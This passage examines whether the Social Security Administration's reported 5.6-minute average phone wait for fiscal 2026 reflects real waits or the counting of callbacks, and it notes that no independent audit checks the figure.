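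*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) claims an average of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, down from 28 in fiscal 2024. It also reports that no caller got a busy message in the last six months of the year. The agency's earlier table gave an average of 8.4 minutes for October to April. If every month counted equally, the average for the remaining five months must have been about 1.7 minutes.

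Such a low figure could reflect shorter waits. In 2025 the system offered callbacks only when the expected wait was over five minutes, so if most waits were shorter than that, few callers would have taken one and the headline figure would be close to the true average. But the headline figure would also fall if the agency began offering callbacks sooner or to more people. Romig and O'Connor wrote in March 2026 that about three-quarters of callers seeking an employee were still using callbacks. At that rate, a headline figure of 5.6 minutes would mean an average total wait of about 13 minutes if callbacks took 10 minutes, and about 52 minutes if they still took 62.

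An overseer could decide between these possibilities with three monthly figures: the wait on hold, the wait for a callback and the share of callers who took one. The agency's telephone system recorded all three in 2025. The inspector general could also check them, but the latest audits, listed in *Social Security Administration Publishes Six New Audit Reports* (2026), from 1 October, cover subjects such as child benefit overpayments and technology spending, and none covers the telephone line. Until someone outside the agency publishes the missing wait times or makes a new set of test calls, the 5.6-minute figure rests on the agency's own account.
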